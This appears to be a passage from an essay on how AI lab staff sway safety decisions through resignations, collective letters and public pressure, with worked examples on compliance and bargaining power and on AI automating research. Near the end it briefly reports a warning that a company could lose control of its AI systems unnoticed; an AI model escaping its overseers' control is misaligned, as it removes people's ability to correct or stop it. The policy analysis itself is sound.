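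The two results are consistent, because when many people turn down a job, the employer has to pay more, and those who object least gain most from accepting. For example, a lab might pay $100,000 a year more than another employer. If one researcher would want an extra $150,000 to do work she thinks is wrong, and another would want only $20,000, only the second takes the job. If the lab raised the difference to $150,000, the first might accept too. Very high pay can therefore reduce the sorting of researchers by how strongly they object, but it does so by persuading people to act against their values.

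The experimental results may not carry over well to frontier labs, because people disagree about whether the work there is wrong. Coxon moved to Anthropic because he thought it took safety seriously. Some of the most worried researchers may choose a lab hoping to reduce the danger there, which is the opposite of the sorting in the experiment. This could change if repeated resignations convince them that they can't reduce the danger.

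A simple example shows what a lab could lose. In a team of 20, half the members comply with safety norms 80% of the time and half comply 40% of the time. The average is 60%. Four of the careful members then resign, and the company hires people of the less careful kind. The team now has six careful members and 14 others, so average compliance is

(6 × 80% + 14 × 40%) ÷ 20 = 52%

Nobody has become less careful, but the average has fallen by 8 points. The size of the fall depends on who replaces the four:

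| What happens after four careful members leave | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Equally careful people replace them | 60% |
| Two careful and two less careful people replace them | 56% |
| Nobody replaces them | 55% |
| Four less careful people replace them | 52% |

The fall could be larger if people copy one another. If the team reacted to colleagues as strongly as people did in the traffic light scenarios (about 0.344 points for each one-point change in others' compliance), the initial 8-point fall would eventually grow to 8 ÷ (1 − 0.344), or about 12 points, leaving compliance near 48%.

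The resignations would have to raise everyone else's compliance by 8 points to make up for the direct loss. That could happen if they frightened management into allowing more time for tests. It is less plausible if they change only who is on the team. The example also counts all safety steps equally, although the careful members may have been the only ones who did the most important step well.

A departure can lead a company to close a whole team. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever left, and its AGI Readiness team that October, when Miles Brundage resigned. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power. The closures don't prove that the departures reduced safety, because OpenAI might have closed these teams anyway and some of their members could continue similar work elsewhere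 in the company.

Not everyone who leaves does so in protest. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams that summer, including the head of safety systems and the head of ethics. Counting all of them as protests would exaggerate dissent. But the selection effect is the same whatever the reason for leaving, if a less careful person gets the job.

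### Safety in numbers

Acting together lowers each person's risk. If a company were willing to fire five people over a letter and chose them at random from those who signed, each person would face a 50% chance of dismissal if ten had signed, but only about 1.4% if 350 had. The company would also find it harder to blame a shared complaint on one difficult employee. A threat to leave is also more serious when more people make it, as with the four researchers who asked for a delay.

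The first people to sign don't have this protection. An organiser could solve this by collecting names in confidence and publishing them only once, say, 200 people have signed. People who would refuse to be among the first few named might sign if their names would appear alongside 199 others. They would have to trust the organiser to keep the list secret, which is harder at a company that searches its staff's phones when investigating leaks.

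Colleagues also have to want the same thing. The July letter gained support by leaving open how and when to slow down, but staff who agreed on that wording might disagree about a six-month pause. Some people may leave the organising to others, since they will share any benefit whether or not they take part. An expressive motive helps, because people have to take part to get the satisfaction of taking a stand.

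Competition law hinders agreements between the companies, but it is much less of an obstacle to employees who petition the government. People familiar with the matter told the New York Times that companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down together. Benton also mentions this risk and asks for legal protection. Staff can therefore convince their own company that it should slow down and still be told that it can't do so without its rivals, while an agreement with those rivals might be illegal. Companies may also find the legal risk a convenient excuse, since each can still delay its own launch without an agreement.

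Public criticism can change some decisions without anyone resigning. In late 2026 Anthropic drew heavy criticism for a draft federal bill that would have limited the states' power over AI. According to Wiblin, the company said it would rewrite part of the bill, but its proposed changes still did not let states halt dangerous training. He urges Anthropic's staff to keep objecting. His account doesn't show how much of the pressure came from staff, so it is only weak evidence for his broader claim that companies fear losing talent.

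### When AI does more of the research

Staff can put pressure on labs by refusing work, resigning or organising because the labs need their work. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* notes that frontier labs increasingly rely on AI for parts of their research and engineering. If AI can take over the work of a researcher who resigns, the lab loses less.

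In the earlier example, each departure cost the company $3 million. If AI reduced that to $1 million, the expected loss from four researchers who each had a 50% chance of leaving would be $2 million, and the manager would refuse the $5 million delay. It would then take 11 such researchers for the expected loss to exceed the cost of the delay.

A few researchers could instead gain bargaining power for a while, because someone who directs a large group of AI agents may be harder to replace than someone who writes code alone. If her departure would cost the company $12 million, a 50% chance of her leaving is an expected loss of $6 million, and she could win the week's delay by herself. She keeps this power only as long as no other person or AI can take over the agents. It is also concentrated in people who may own many shares and have close ties to management.

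Automation would also reduce the number of people who know about a project and might object, refuse to work on it or tell a regulator. If five people and many AI agents could do work that once needed 50 engineers, a company could more easily choose staff who agree with it. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing.

Staff who expect to become easier to replace have a reason to use their influence soon, and to ask for things that will last. A week's delay helps with only one launch, but permanent access for outside evaluators, or a published rule on who can stop a training run, would still be useful after many of the people who demanded it had left.
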